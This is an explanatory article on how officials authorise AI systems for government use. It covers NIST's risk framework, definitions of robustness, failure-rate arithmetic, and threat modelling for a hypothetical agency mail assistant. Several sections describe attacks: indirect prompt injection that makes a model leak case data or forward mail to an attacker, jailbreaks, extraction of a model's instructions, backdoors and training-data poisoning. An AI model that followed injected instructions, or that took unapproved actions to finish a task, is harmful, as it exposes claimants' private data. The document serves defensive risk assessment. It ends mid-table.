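# Probabilistic risk assessment and model robustness in the security authorisation of AI systems

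## What a security authorisation decides, and why AI models make it harder

Security authorisation is a senior official's formal decision that an information system may operate because its remaining security risk is acceptable. US agencies usually call the result an authorisation to operate, or ATO. The official who signs it has reviewed the risk that remains after every safeguard is in place and is personally accountable for it, but does not declare the system secure.

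Agencies now want to put machine-learning models inside systems that need this signature, but models are hard to fit into the process. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which developers set by training it on examples rather than by writing rules. It gets some inputs wrong, and more when someone is trying to make it fail, and no repair eliminates the failures. Officials deciding whether to accept that risk can draw on two lines of work. Robustness testing measures how far a model's behaviour holds up under unusual or hostile inputs. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lists the ways harm can occur, estimates how often each occurs and how bad it is, and carries the uncertainty in those estimates through to the result.

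### The seven steps

Authorisation is the sixth of seven steps in the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018): prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. The framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops security standards for US federal systems. The White House budget office requires federal agencies to follow it, and state governments and private firms may use it. The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, applies the same steps to both weapons and office systems under its own instruction, DoD (2022). The framework has critics, some of whom want it replaced. NIST designed it to apply to any technology, so it covers systems that contain AI models, but none of its steps is specific to models.

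In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency wants a language model to read incoming letters, look up each sender's file and draft a reply.

In the prepare step, the agency assigns roles, decides how much risk it will tolerate and works out what the system is for. The authorising official also sets the authorisation boundary, which defines what the decision will cover. To categorise the system, its owner then rates the harm that would result if the case files leaked, if somebody altered them, or if the service stopped. The level is low, moderate or high, and a system with several parts takes the level of its highest-rated part.

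Next the owner selects controls, which are required safeguards or practices listed by code in the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue. The owner tailors the set to the system's risks. The system can inherit some controls from elsewhere in the organisation, such as the guards and locked doors at the agency's data centre. Staff implement the rest and document how they work in this system. An assessor then checks whether the staff implemented each control correctly, and whether it operates as intended and produces the desired outcome.

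The authorising official decides only after that. A system that goes live enters the monitor step and stays there until the agency retires it. Staff watch for changes to the system and its surroundings, reassess the controls on a schedule and report to the official. Agencies typically take the steps in order the first time. Afterwards the order is looser, because the owner may have to go back to selecting controls after a discovery during monitoring.

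An owner can also start from a control overlay, a set of controls adjusted for one kind of system. NIST is developing a series of these for AI, with planned versions for text-generating assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October 2026, following an executive order of 29 September that told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The new name appears in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026). Documents issued earlier keep their wording, and existing legal definitions also stand for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, so authorisation documents from late 2026 may well use both vocabularies.

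### Who does what, and what the official reads

The system owner makes the case for the system, selects and implements the controls, fixes the deficiencies the assessor finds and usually assembles the documents. The control assessor, who may be one person or a team, tests the controls, reports the results, judges how severe each deficiency is and advises how to correct it. The authorising official decides how independent the assessor must be. To protect the findings, NIST has the assessor retest after a repair and update the report without removing the original results. An owner who disagrees can attach a written rebuttal, which also leaves those results unchanged.

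Only the authorising official can accept the risk. A designated representative may run almost the whole process but cannot sign the authorisation. In federal agencies the official must be a government employee, so a model vendor cannot make the decision, however much of the evidence it supplies. DoD also requires its officials to have expertise in the technology the system uses. It prefers to appoint them from the part of the organisation that owns the mission, so that the same person weighs operational need against security.

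What the official decides on is the authorisation package. It contains:

- the security plan, which describes the controls and how they work in this system
- the assessment report, with the assessor's findings and recommendations
- the plan of action and milestones, or POA&M, a tracked list of known weaknesses with the tasks, resources and dates for fixing them
- an executive summary.

Systems that process personal data also need a privacy plan and a privacy assessment. The official may ask for anything else that would help. Test results about a model are likely to enter the package this way, because no document on the standard list has to include a failure rate. Before deciding, the official consults the risk executive, a person or group that looks at risk across the organisation, because a single official may not see how many other systems depend on this one.

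The owner repairs some deficiencies during the assessment, before the package reaches the official. For any that remain, the owner can commit to a repair and enter it in the POA&M, or the official can accept the deficiency as residual risk. An accepted deficiency needs no POA&M entry, but it stays on record in the assessment report, and staff monitor it in case the threat or any other factor affecting the risk changes.

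### The possible decisions

An ATO comes with terms and conditions and normally an expiry date. The official can use the terms to reduce the risk, for instance by allowing fewer users, restricting the hours of use, requiring more logging or enabling only some functions. The DoD treats an "ATO with conditions" as a separate type of decision, alongside the plain ATO, the denial and the interim authorisation to test. NIST has merged the last of these into the ordinary ATO, so an official who wants to test a system under live conditions before all its controls are ready can authorise it for only as long as the tests take.

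An official denies authorisation when the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it immediately. A new system then stays off, and one that is already running stops. An official can also rescind an authorisation later, for example because the owner broke its terms or let the monitoring lapse.

An ongoing authorisation has no expiry date. Instead, the official keeps reviewing the risk. NIST requires that the system first pass a complete initial review from scratch, and that the organisation have a monitoring programme that checks the controls rigorously and often enough. The official then reviews the evidence at set intervals, and immediately after a trigger event, such as news of a threat or a significant change to the system. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the official can demand further work or withdraw permission.

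An agency that uses a shared or cloud service can issue an authorisation to use. Its authorising official reviews the package that another federal body has already used to grant an ATO, asks for more controls or information if the package is insufficient, and accepts the risk to the agency's own data. This matters for AI because agencies will often use a model through another organisation's service.

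Under the DoD instruction, components below the level of a system go through a separate procedure called "Assess Only" and do not receive an ATO. A model on its own would ordinarily count as such a component, so the official authorises the system containing the model, with its particular users, data and connections. The same model could be acceptable in a tool that sorts public documents but unacceptable in one that can open case files.

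### How assessors and officials normally rate risk

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), also known as SP 800-30, is the usual manual for judging how serious a weakness is. It lists four elements of a classic risk assessment: threats, vulnerabilities, the impact on missions and operations, and the likelihood that a threat will exploit a vulnerability.

Likelihood is itself a combination of two judgements, which The Art of Service's *Likelihood and Impact Determination* sets out. One is how likely an adversary is to start the attack, given that adversary's capability, intent and choice of targets. The other is how likely the attack is to do harm once it has begun, given the weaknesses of the system. Impact takes in harm to the organisation's operations and assets, to individuals, to other organisations and to the nation. Likelihood and impact each take one of five levels,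 and the pair gives the level of risk. The website Rolling Thunder Security summarises the likelihood levels roughly as follows:

| Level | Score | The threat event is |
|---|---|---|
| Very High | 10 | almost certain to start or occur |
| High | 8 | highly likely |
| Moderate | 5 | somewhat likely |
| Low | 2 | unlikely |
| Very Low | 0 | highly unlikely |

These levels are expert judgements in words, with numbers attached. An assessor who writes 8 for one threat and 2 for another has ranked them without claiming that the first is four times as likely. Ranking is probably good enough for much ordinary security work, since nobody has the data for anything finer. At DoD, when a system's risk level is High or Very High, the chief information officer of the military department or agency concerned must review the case and record agreement or disagreement before the ATO is issued.

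The verdict on each control is coarser still, because the assessor marks it either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". Every "other than satisfied" finding goes to the authorising official as a deficiency. NIST counts a deficiency as a vulnerability only if an attacker could exploit it.

### What changes when a component is a model

Suppose the benefits agency's system has an ordinary software flaw. A search box passes whatever the user types straight to the database, so a carefully worded search brings up other people's files. The flaw is either present or absent, so an assessor can prove it with one demonstration and mark the control other than satisfied. A programmer changes a few lines, the assessor repeats the search, nothing comes back, and the owner closes the POA&M entry. The flaw is in a specific part of the code and can be fully repaired, although a hurried patch can miss a variant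 of it and other flaws may lie undiscovered elsewhere.

Now suppose that some letters contain sentences written to look like instructions to the model. In testing, the model follows them in 3 of every 100 such letters (an invented figure) and puts another claimant's details into the draft reply. This behaviour comes from a very large number of weights acting together, not from a faulty line of code, and engineers have no dependable way to find and correct only the responsible weights. They can retrain the model on examples of the attack, put a filter in front of it, or limit which files it can open. Retraining might bring the rate down to 1%, or it might do so only for the letters in the test and leave the rate higher for letters phrased in a way that nobody tried.

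The paperwork has no natural place for such a result. The assessor must still mark the control satisfied or other than satisfied, and neither mark records the rate. In the POA&M, the owner can promise a date for the next round of retraining or for a lower rate, but not for eliminating the weakness. Whatever weakness remains after retraining goes to the official as residual risk. If the testers' method was sound, the measured rate is more useful to the official than the usual guess on a five-level scale.

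One difficulty is that the same input can give different outputs. Language models usually pick each next piece of text partly at random from the more likely candidates, so a letter that did no harm the first time may do harm the next. Operators can turn off most of this randomness, which makes the result for a particular letter more repeatable, but a letter that makes the same request in other words may still give a different result. A single trial, whether clean or failed, is therefore little evidence of how often failures occur. Testers need many trials to estimate that rate.

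The rate also rises when somebody goes looking for failures. Most people who write to a benefits agency are not trying to make the model misbehave, but an attacker is, and will try again after failing. If every hostile letter had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* letters would be 1 − 0.97^*k*. This chance passes 50% at 23 letters and reaches 95% at 100. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is only a starting point. An attacker who builds on whatever nearly worked should succeed more often than this, while one who keeps sending the same letter to a model with the randomness turned off will get the same refusal each time.

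This makes the likelihood scale hard to apply. One attempt with a 3% chance of success is "unlikely", which is rated Low. Over a hundred such attempts, at least one success is close to "almost certain", which is rated Very High. The weakness is the same in both cases, but the rating rises with the number of attempts, which depends on matters outside the model, such as whether the agency limits how many letters it will process from one sender. The official can conclude very little from a failure rate without knowing the number of attempts.

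Updating a model can also invalidate earlier test results. The repair to the search box left the rest of the system much as it was, so an assessor could reasonably retest only that part. NIST relies on this being the normal case. When a significant change leads to a new authorisation action, the organisation targets only the controls that the change affects and reuses earlier results wherever possible. But retraining alters weights that all of the model's tasks share, so a model that has learnt to ignore instructions in letters may now misread letters in Spanish or refuse honest requests. The earlier 3% applies only to the earlier version, and the agency will not know about new faults until somebody tests for them. If a vendor hosts the model, the agency may not learn that the version has changed. NIST warned in 2018 that changes by external providers can be difficult to detect.

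## What robustness means, and which meaning an authorisation needs

Standards bodies, researchers and lawmakers use "robustness" for several different properties, and a system can have one without the others. The benefits agency's model may read bad handwriting well and still follow an instruction an attacker has hidden in a typed letter. When an authorisation package describes a model as robust, the official has to find out which property the testers measured and under what conditions.

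### The definitions in force

NIST's broadest definition of robustness is in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risk that is separate from the seven-step authorisation framework. Under this definition, a system is robust if it performs as well as usual when conditions vary. NIST took the wording from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 technical specification, and treats robustness as a synonym for generalisability. The definition covers unanticipated uses, in which NIST also expects the system to keep potential harm to people low. NIST covers attacks mainly under a different heading, "secure and resilient", although it notes that resilience relates to robustness and extends to hostile use. NIST is revising the voluntary framework, so the wording may change.

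A second NIST publication, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses "robustness" much more narrowly, to describe machine-learning algorithms and systems that can withstand attacks on their security and privacy. This usage excludes failures that no attacker caused, such as ordinary inaccuracy. The publication cites the risk framework for it, although the framework's definition is wider. A vendor that claims to meet "NIST's definition of robustness" could therefore have run either of two quite different kinds of test.

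The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) publish a joint series on the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. The first part, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), surveys assessment methods. The second, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is about mathematical proof and covers both natural and adversarial changes to the input. It treats robustness as relative to a *domain*, the set of inputs the network may receive. A local property concerns inputs near one test input *x*. It might require the network to give the same output, *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*), for every *x′* within a chosen distance of *x*. In ISO/IEC's example, a network that labels a picture "car" should still do so after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. A proof of this covers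 only that picture. A global property holds for all possible inputs and is harder to specify.

ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of a third part, on statistical testing, that widens the general definition to performance "under any circumstances", which no system could meet literally. The draft's working categories are more useful. In-domain robustness covers unusual conditions within the intended use, and out-of-distribution robustness covers inputs from outside it or in different proportions. The draft puts attacks in the in-domain category and describes them as inputs with slight changes that cause a wrong response. This description fits an image classifier, where an attacker alters a few pixels, but it fits the benefits agency poorly because someone writing a hostile letter does not have to stay close to any original.

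The EU's AI Act separates accidental failure from attack. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Paragraph 4 treats robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which providers may achieve with backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 treats cybersecurity as resilience against unauthorised outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. It covers inputs designed to make the model err, tampered training data and attacks on confidentiality. The robustness evidence that a vendor prepared for the Act may therefore contain no attack results.

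These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

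### Four properties under one word

Between them, these documents cover four properties, and they divide them up differently:

| Document | Unusual but innocent inputs | Deliberate attack | Repeated runs | Recovery after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI risk framework | Robustness | Security and resilience | Not named separately | Resilience |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Out of scope | Robustness | Not in the definition | Not in the definition |
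| ISO/IEC, part 2 | Robustness | Robustness | Not in the definition | Not in the definition |
| ISO/IEC, draft part 3 | Robustness | Robustness | Not in the definition | Partly, through hand-over to a person |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Robustness | Cybersecurity | Partly, as consistent performance over the system's life | Robustness |

The properties also affect the three security objectives differently: confidentiality (only the right people see the information), integrity (the information stays correct) and availability (the information is there when people need it).

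Steady performance on innocent inputs mostly protects integrity and availability. A smudged scan may lead the model to state the wrong payment or produce no draft at all. Confidentiality suffers too if the model misreads a reference number and opens a stranger's file. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this property for agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a database. The score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. Most of the 15 models tested scored near 1 when tools failed or data formats changed, but scores varied a good deal when the researchers reworded the request. Because the score is relative, an agent that gets 40% of tasks right in both conditions scores 1.

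Resistance to deliberate attack affects all three objectives. It differs from steady performance because an attacker chooses the input. Let *f*(*x*) be the chance that letter *x* causes a disclosure. The agency's exposure to innocent senders depends on the average of *f* over the letters people normally write, while its exposure to attackers depends on the largest *f* among the letters they can find and send. If one letter in a million always causes a disclosure and the rest never do, the average is one in a million, but an attacker who discovers that letter succeeds every time. Good results on innocent inputs are therefore very weak evidence about attacks. Rabanser and colleagues did not study attacks, so their robustness scores cannot support a claim about them.

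Consistency means that the same system, given the same task under the same conditions, gets the same result. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and calculated

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂ₜ* − 1)²

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂ₜ* is the share of runs in which task *t* succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and one that succeeds half the time contributes 0. Suppose that two systems each handle 70% of letters correctly. One always succeeds on the same 70 letters in every hundred and always fails on the other 30, so *C* = 1. The other has a 70% chance on every letter, so *C* = 0.4² = 0.16. Their accuracy is identical. But staff can find a fixed set of failures and deal with it, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out, and they cannot do that when the failures move around.

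Consistency was low for all 15 models, which included releases up to mid-2026, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers set randomness to zero wherever the vendor allowed it, so an agency should not assume that this setting makes an agent repeatable. Five runs give only a rough consistency score for any single task. A task with a true success rate of one half would score 0.2 on average over five runs, rather than 0, through chance alone.

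Inconsistency mainly threatens integrity, since two claimants with the same facts may get different answers. It can also affect availability, because the time and computing power a task needs may vary widely from run to run. But consistency alone doesn't make a model secure, since a model could leak a file every time it reads a certain letter.

NIST mostly uses "resilience" to mean recovery, which is a return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event, or a safe and gradual decline if the system cannot keep going. Recovery mainly helps availability, since the agency can go back to drafting by hand while engineers repair the model. It can restore integrity if staff have kept the earlier version of a record. It does almost nothing for confidentiality, because nobody can take back details that a stranger has already read.

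A security authorisation needs separate evidence on each of the four properties. NIST's guide to risk assessment counts human error and equipment failure as threats alongside adversaries, so the package should cover accidental failures too. Resistance to attack deserves the most attention because it affects every objective and good results on the other three properties cannot substitute for evidence of it.

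### Why a model alone has no robustness figure

Robustness depends on the system, what counts as failure, the set of inputs and, where there is an attacker, the attacker's knowledge and resources. A change in any of these can change the failure rate, even if the model's weights stay the same.

A change in the inputs can change a system's accuracy even when the system stays the same. ISO/IEC gives the example of a speech recogniser intended for a population that is half male and half female but deployed where 80% of speakers are male. Suppose it is right 95% of the time for men and 85% for women. Its accuracy would be 90% in the intended population and 93% in the new one. It would be 87% if 80% of speakers were female.

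The rest of the system matters at least as much. Suppose the benefits agency stops giving its model access to every case file and uses ordinary software to give it only the file of the person who wrote in. The model is as easy to trick as before, but tricking it no longer reveals another claimant's details. The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. If a caseworker catches half the bad drafts and the agency counts only bad replies that are sent, the rate is half what it would be if the agency counted every bad draft.

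Robustness also depends on the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, by someone with full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, by someone who can do little more than submit inputs and see the outputs, with grey-box attacks in between. A filter that stops people who do not know it exists may do little against an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack to beat it.

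Robustness may not be a property of the model alone, even when some models resist attack better than others in test after test. Such comparisons are useful for choosing between models, but they hold everything else fixed, and the ranking may change with a different task or attacker. The ISO/IEC draft recommends that testers use two of its measures only to compare networks, not as an absolute assessment of any one network.

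### How to write a robustness claim

A robustness claim should state every term of the relation, so that an assessor can test it and an official can see what it leaves out. It has seven elements:

- **System version:** the model, its standing instructions, its filters, its tools and its permissions.
- **Failure event:** an outcome worded so precisely that two assessors would agree on whether it happened.
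- **Input set:** the kinds of input the claim covers, including language, format and length.
- **Attacker knowledge:** what the attacker knows about the model and its defences.
- **Attacker budget:** how many attempts the attacker gets, and with how much time, money and feedback.
- **Rate:** how often the failure event happens, and out of what.
- **Confidence:** how sure the testers are that the true rate is no higher.

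Vendors often write something like "the model is robust to prompt injection". Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in material the model will read, as in the hostile letters. The sentence gives none of the seven elements except, loosely, a type of attack. A full version for the benefits agency might read as follows, with invented figures:

> With 95% confidence, at most 2% of attacks on version 2.4 of the letter-drafting system, configured as in the security plan, put another claimant's details into a draft reply. An attack consists of up to 20 typed letters in English or Spanish, each no more than two pages long. The sender knows how the filter works, cannot see the model's weights, and reads each reply before writing again.

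The rate in this claim is per attack, whereas the earlier figure of 3% was per letter. If letters succeeded independently, a 3% rate per letter would let about 46% of 20-letter attacks through. Keeping that share to 2% would require a rate of about 0.1% per letter. A package that gives "3%" or "2%" without the unit can therefore be very misleading.

The claim also does not cover handwritten letters, letters in French, or false statements about what a claimant owes, each of which needs its own claim. The 95% confidence accounts only for sampling error in the tests. If the testers were less skilful than the real attackers, the true rate could be far higher, and the stated confidence would not reflect this.

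The ISO/IEC draft would already require some of this. An organisation would have to document the intended domain, the unusual conditions it is testing for and, where the method needs it, the behaviour it expects. It would also have to set the pass mark before the assessment, so that a team cannot choose a threshold to fit the result. The list does not include what an attacker knows or how many attempts an attacker may make, so a security assessor has to add both.

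### Trade-offs and missing guarantees

Vassilev and colleagues report that AI systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do poorly against attackers, while systems optimised to resist attack may be less accurate and less fair. They plot the options by accuracy and adversarial robustness. An option can be ruled out if another does better on one measure and no worse on the other. The remaining options form the *Pareto front*, along which improving one measure worsens the other. In most cases calculation can't determine which point on the front is best, so the organisation has to decide which measure it values more.

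The official needs to see accuracy on ordinary letters next to each robustness claim, measured on the same version with the same settings, because a system that rejected every letter would satisfy any claimed limit on disclosure. At the benefits agency, a filter that looks for instructions in letters will also catch honest ones, such as a letter that says "please ignore my last letter". If it wrongly holds back 4% of 10,000 honest letters a month, 400 people wait longer for a reply.

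It is not settled how firm the trade-off is. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a set of slides for a 2025 forum, Vassilev (2025) called it impossible to maximise all the attributes of trustworthy AI at once. In the longer publication, he and his colleagues say only that it may not be possible, and they describe the full character of these trade-offs as an open research problem. An assessor is safer relying on the more cautious wording.

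Nor can an agency fall back on a general proof of security. Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Several theoretical results also limit what any defence could achieve:

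- Detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly in the first place, so putting a detector in front of the model does not escape the problem.
- No detector can always separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones when the two kinds overlap.
- If a language model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it leaves the model open to attack.

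These results rule out a guarantee against every possible attacker, but in an authorisation the attacker usually has limits. The prompt that must exist may be very long or very hard to find, and a system could still have a low failure rate against someone who can send only 20 letters. This is the main reason for putting the attacker's budget in the claim. Vassilev's conclusion in the slides that such results make security "intractable" is therefore too strong for an authorisation. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing before deployment, since it can make an attack require more effort or money than many attackers will spend, but they advise organisations with high stakes to consider further measures.

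Narrower statements can be proved. The formal methods in ISO/IEC's second part end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. But they need a lot of computation, and Vassilev and colleagues judge that they need more research before they can handle today's large models. It is also hard to state what to prove, because nobody has an exact mathematical description of "a letter that contains an instruction to the model", as they do for rotating a picture by 5 degrees.

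### Whether to require robustness of the model or of the whole system

If no model is fully robust, there is a good case for an agency to require robustness only of the complete system. The official authorises a system, and a model can disclose only the data that the system lets it reach. File permissions still hold when an attacker thinks of a new phrase. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers whose models read untrusted material may assume that prompt injection is possible and build accordingly, for example by dividing the work among models with different permissions. ISO/IEC likewise accepts that an organisation may achieve robustness through organisational measures, such as handing control to an operator. A separate pass mark for the model could lead an agency to reject a safe system because its model is weak, or to trust a strong model with far more data than it needs.

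The case for also requiring the model itself to be robust is that outer limits cannot stop every failure. The agency's model has to read letters and write replies. If a hostile letter makes it tell a claimant that she owes money, it has used only the access that its job requires. The outer safeguards may also depend on models. A filter is often another model, and handing a letter to a person works only if something has first detected that the letter is unusual, which is the detection problem again. One vendor's model may also be used in hundreds of systems, so a single weakness exposes all of them at once. An agency that rents access to the model usually has to rely on the vendor to retrain it.

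On balance, the requirement that decides the authorisation should apply to the system, because the failure event can't be defined outside it. To find out whether the model also needs its own requirement for a particular event, the owner can suppose that an attacker controls everything the model writes. If the event still cannot happen, the official does not need evidence about the model for that event. For example, the attacker could not obtain another claimant's details if separate software gives the model only the sender's file, nothing carries over from other letters, and the developers never trained the model on case files. But control of the model is enough to produce a false demand for money. For that event, the official needs a robustness claim for the model as this system uses it, and a figure for how often caseworkers would miss the error.

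## Setting the boundary, the threats and the failure events

In this invented example, the benefits agency now wants a mail assistant that takes actions as well as drafting text. A language model reads each incoming email and its attachments, queries the case database to find out what the email concerns, and forwards it with a short summary to whoever should deal with it. That is usually a caseworker, but it may be a clinic or a tribunal outside the agency. Many senders leave out their reference number, so the assistant can search every case. A vendor runs the model on its own servers, and staff do not check messages before the assistant forwards them.

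The agency worries most that text hidden in a message will cause the assistant to send case data outside. Before anyone can test for this, the owner has to settle what the system includes, how somebody might attack it, and exactly which outcomes count as failures.

### What the boundary encloses

The DoD's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) gives the most detailed US advice on setting the boundary. It divides an AI system into the model and an infrastructure layer, which is the equipment and software that host the model, supply its computing power and monitor its security. The infrastructure layer has an authorisation boundary and needs an ATO, while the model inside it needs only the "Assess Only" procedure mentioned earlier.

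In that procedure, the cybersecurity team identifies the requirements that apply to the model, tailors the controls and assesses the model before use. The results then become part of the infrastructure's authorisation package. DoD expects them to cover the model's origin, training and later changes, as well as the findings from scans and security tests. Where applicable, the team adds a software bill of materials, an inventory of the software's components. A control assessor reviews the combined package before it goes to the authorising official. DoD acknowledges that there is no single standard for how much evidence is enough, so it advises development teams to agree with the official on what they must show at each stage.

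Under the same guidance, adding a model to a system that already has an ATO typically does not require a new one, although the official has the final say. The agency's mail system already has an ATO, but adding the assistant would give that system access to every case file. This clearly changes the risk, and DoD advises a new authorisation when the risk changes.

To find the boundary, the owner can trace every source of text that reaches the model and every place its output can go. The boundary should enclose the software that passes mail to the model, the model's standing instructions, the filters, the query and forwarding tools, the assistant's user account and the logs. The case database probably has its own ATO, in which case it stays outside the boundary and connects to the assistant. DoD requires an agreement for each such connection that states how the two systems interact and on whose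 authority. The forwarding tool is easy to leave out because it looks like part of the existing mail system. If it is left out, the package will describe an assistant that can read and search but cannot send, and neither authorisation will cover the failure that worries the agency most.

### What the agency can test and what it must trust

The authorisation package includes evidence about the model wherever the model runs, but the hosting arrangement determines how much of that evidence the agency can produce itself. Tools raise further questions however the model is hosted.

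| Arrangement | What the agency can test or inspect | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the agency's own servers | The weights, the exact version, the servers and the network, with as many attacks as time allows | How the developers trained the model, and whether anyone planted hidden behaviour in it |
| Model on a vendor's servers | The model's outputs, and the agency's own filters, permissions and logs | All of the above, plus which version is running, what the vendor stores and who can read it |
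| Agent with tools, hosted either way | Each tool, its permissions and the places it can reach | Whatever the hosting leaves on trust, plus the outside services behind the tools and any sequence of actions that nobody tried |

Running the model in-house gives the agency the most access, but the agency can still learn little about what the weights contain. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, a security framework from the US research organisation MITRE, observe that most organisations acquire their models with little or no way to determine the risks. One such risk is a backdoor, behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study of US Air Force systems, concluded that testing against all possible triggers is intractable.

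The agency can be more certain about its own data. If processing a case file leaves the model's weights unchanged, the model does not retain the file. But if the agency retrains the model on case files, Kressel and colleagues advise treating the model itself as sensitive, because someone may be able to extract the files' contents with the right prompts.

When a vendor hosts the model, the agency and the vendor share responsibility for many of the controls. Kressel and colleagues call these "hybrid" controls, and the owner has to document which parts of each the agency implements and which it inherits from the vendor. For example, the vendor can protect its servers, but only the agency can limit which cases the query tool opens.

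An agent's tools are ordinary software that an assessor can check one at a time, but the model can use them in too many different sequences to check them all. An agent with five possible actions at each of six steps has 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sequences, without counting differences in the content of the emails. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* distinguishes systems that generate content from agents, which make decisions and act with limited human supervision. The mail assistant writes summaries, but it also forwards mail without approval, so the owner should start from the overlay for agents.

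### The attack classes

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on AI by the stage of the model's life cycle, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and controls. For the agency, what the attacker controls matters most, because anyone with an email address can write some of what the assistant reads.

*Evasion* attacks target predictive models, which classify things or forecast outcomes. The attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, as when small changes to a stop sign make a vision system read it as a speed limit sign. The agency's spam filter is probably a predictive model, and an attacker may need to get past it before reaching the mail assistant, whose main model is not predictive.

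*Poisoning* happens during training. The attacker tampers with the training data or the model to degrade the model's overall performance, cause errors on chosen inputs or plant a backdoor. This can be practical because some publishers distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace the content. Vassilev and colleagues also cite research in which backdoors survived further training by the model's new users and additional safety training. If the agency retrained the assistant on its incoming mail, every sender would supply training data.

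*Privacy attacks* extract information about the training data or the model. An attacker may work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, reconstruct the record, or copy the model by studying its answers. The model's standing instructions can also leak: for some combinations of model and dataset, researchers recovered more than 60% of such instructions with a small, fixed set of questions. Attacks on training data threaten case files only if the model was trained on those files. The mail assistant instead looks up case data as it works, which exposes the data to prompt injection.

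In a *direct prompting* attack, the attacker is a user of the system. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, which bypasses the restrictions developers place on a model's output. At the agency, the attacker might be a caseworker who tries to get the assistant to open files unrelated to his work.

The hostile letters are an example of *indirect prompt injection*, an attack that comes from a third party instead of a user. It is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind database attacks like the one on the search box described earlier. Programmers can fix the search box by keeping commands separate from data, but current defences against prompt injection do not give full protection. Their taxonomy includes an example very close to the mail assistant, in which an attacker's message could instruct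 a model built into an email program to forward certain emails to the attacker. In another example, the message tells the model to send similar messages to everyone in the user's contact list, so the attack spreads like a worm.

*Supply chain* attacks reach the agency through something it gets from others, such as a ready-made model, a dataset or a plug-in. They overlap with poisoning because a supplier may pass on a poisoned model without knowing it.

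Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers, to other taxonomies, but the package still has to cover them. The National Academies found that conventional threats frequently dominate the new ones, and recommended strong cyber defence as the first protection for an AI component. That is good advice where an attacker has to break in to reach the model. It helps the mail assistant less, because the agency invites mail from the public and a hostile sender can reach the model without breaking in. Indirect prompt injection therefore deserves the most testing here.

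### The model as a source of unauthorised action

The assistant's actions depend partly on text from strangers, so its account does not fit security staff's normal assumption that an authorised account acts for a person who is accountable for it.

An attacker who controlled everything the assistant wrote could search any case and forward the results to any address. The attack requires the assistant to read mail from outsiders, open other people's cases and send data out, so it would fail if the agency completely removed any one of these abilities. The agency wants to keep all three, so the official needs evidence of how often the attack would succeed.

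Failures can also occur without hostile text, such as when a model misreads an address or takes an unapproved step to finish its task. The boundary may also fail without its operators knowing, so assessors should try to cross it rather than rely on the network diagram.

Network defenders also need to know what the assistant is allowed to do. DoD wants connection agreements partly so that defenders do not mistake an AI system's activity for an attack. Defenders who have learnt to expect the assistant's traffic may also make the opposite mistake and ignore it when an attacker is directing it. A separate user account for the assistant, with a written list of permitted actions, would make both mistakes less likely.

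### From threats to controls

MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, compiled from real attacks and demonstrations by security researchers. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data. Each technique has an identifier; prompt injection is AML.T0051.

DoD took many of the threats in its guide from ATLAS, but its tables do not show which control is meant to stop which threat. For systems in use, the guide lists 23 threats beside a single general paragraph of mitigations, followed by a long list of controls. SAFE-AI is more useful for this purpose. Kressel and colleagues give each threat its own row, with the relevant ATLAS technique, the NIST controls that apply and the risk likely to remain. They assign the controls to four parts of the system: the environment, the AI platform,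 the model and the data. In all they select 100 controls, whose codes can later serve as headings for the evidence. Four of the rows bear directly on the mail assistant:

| Threat | Controls include | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
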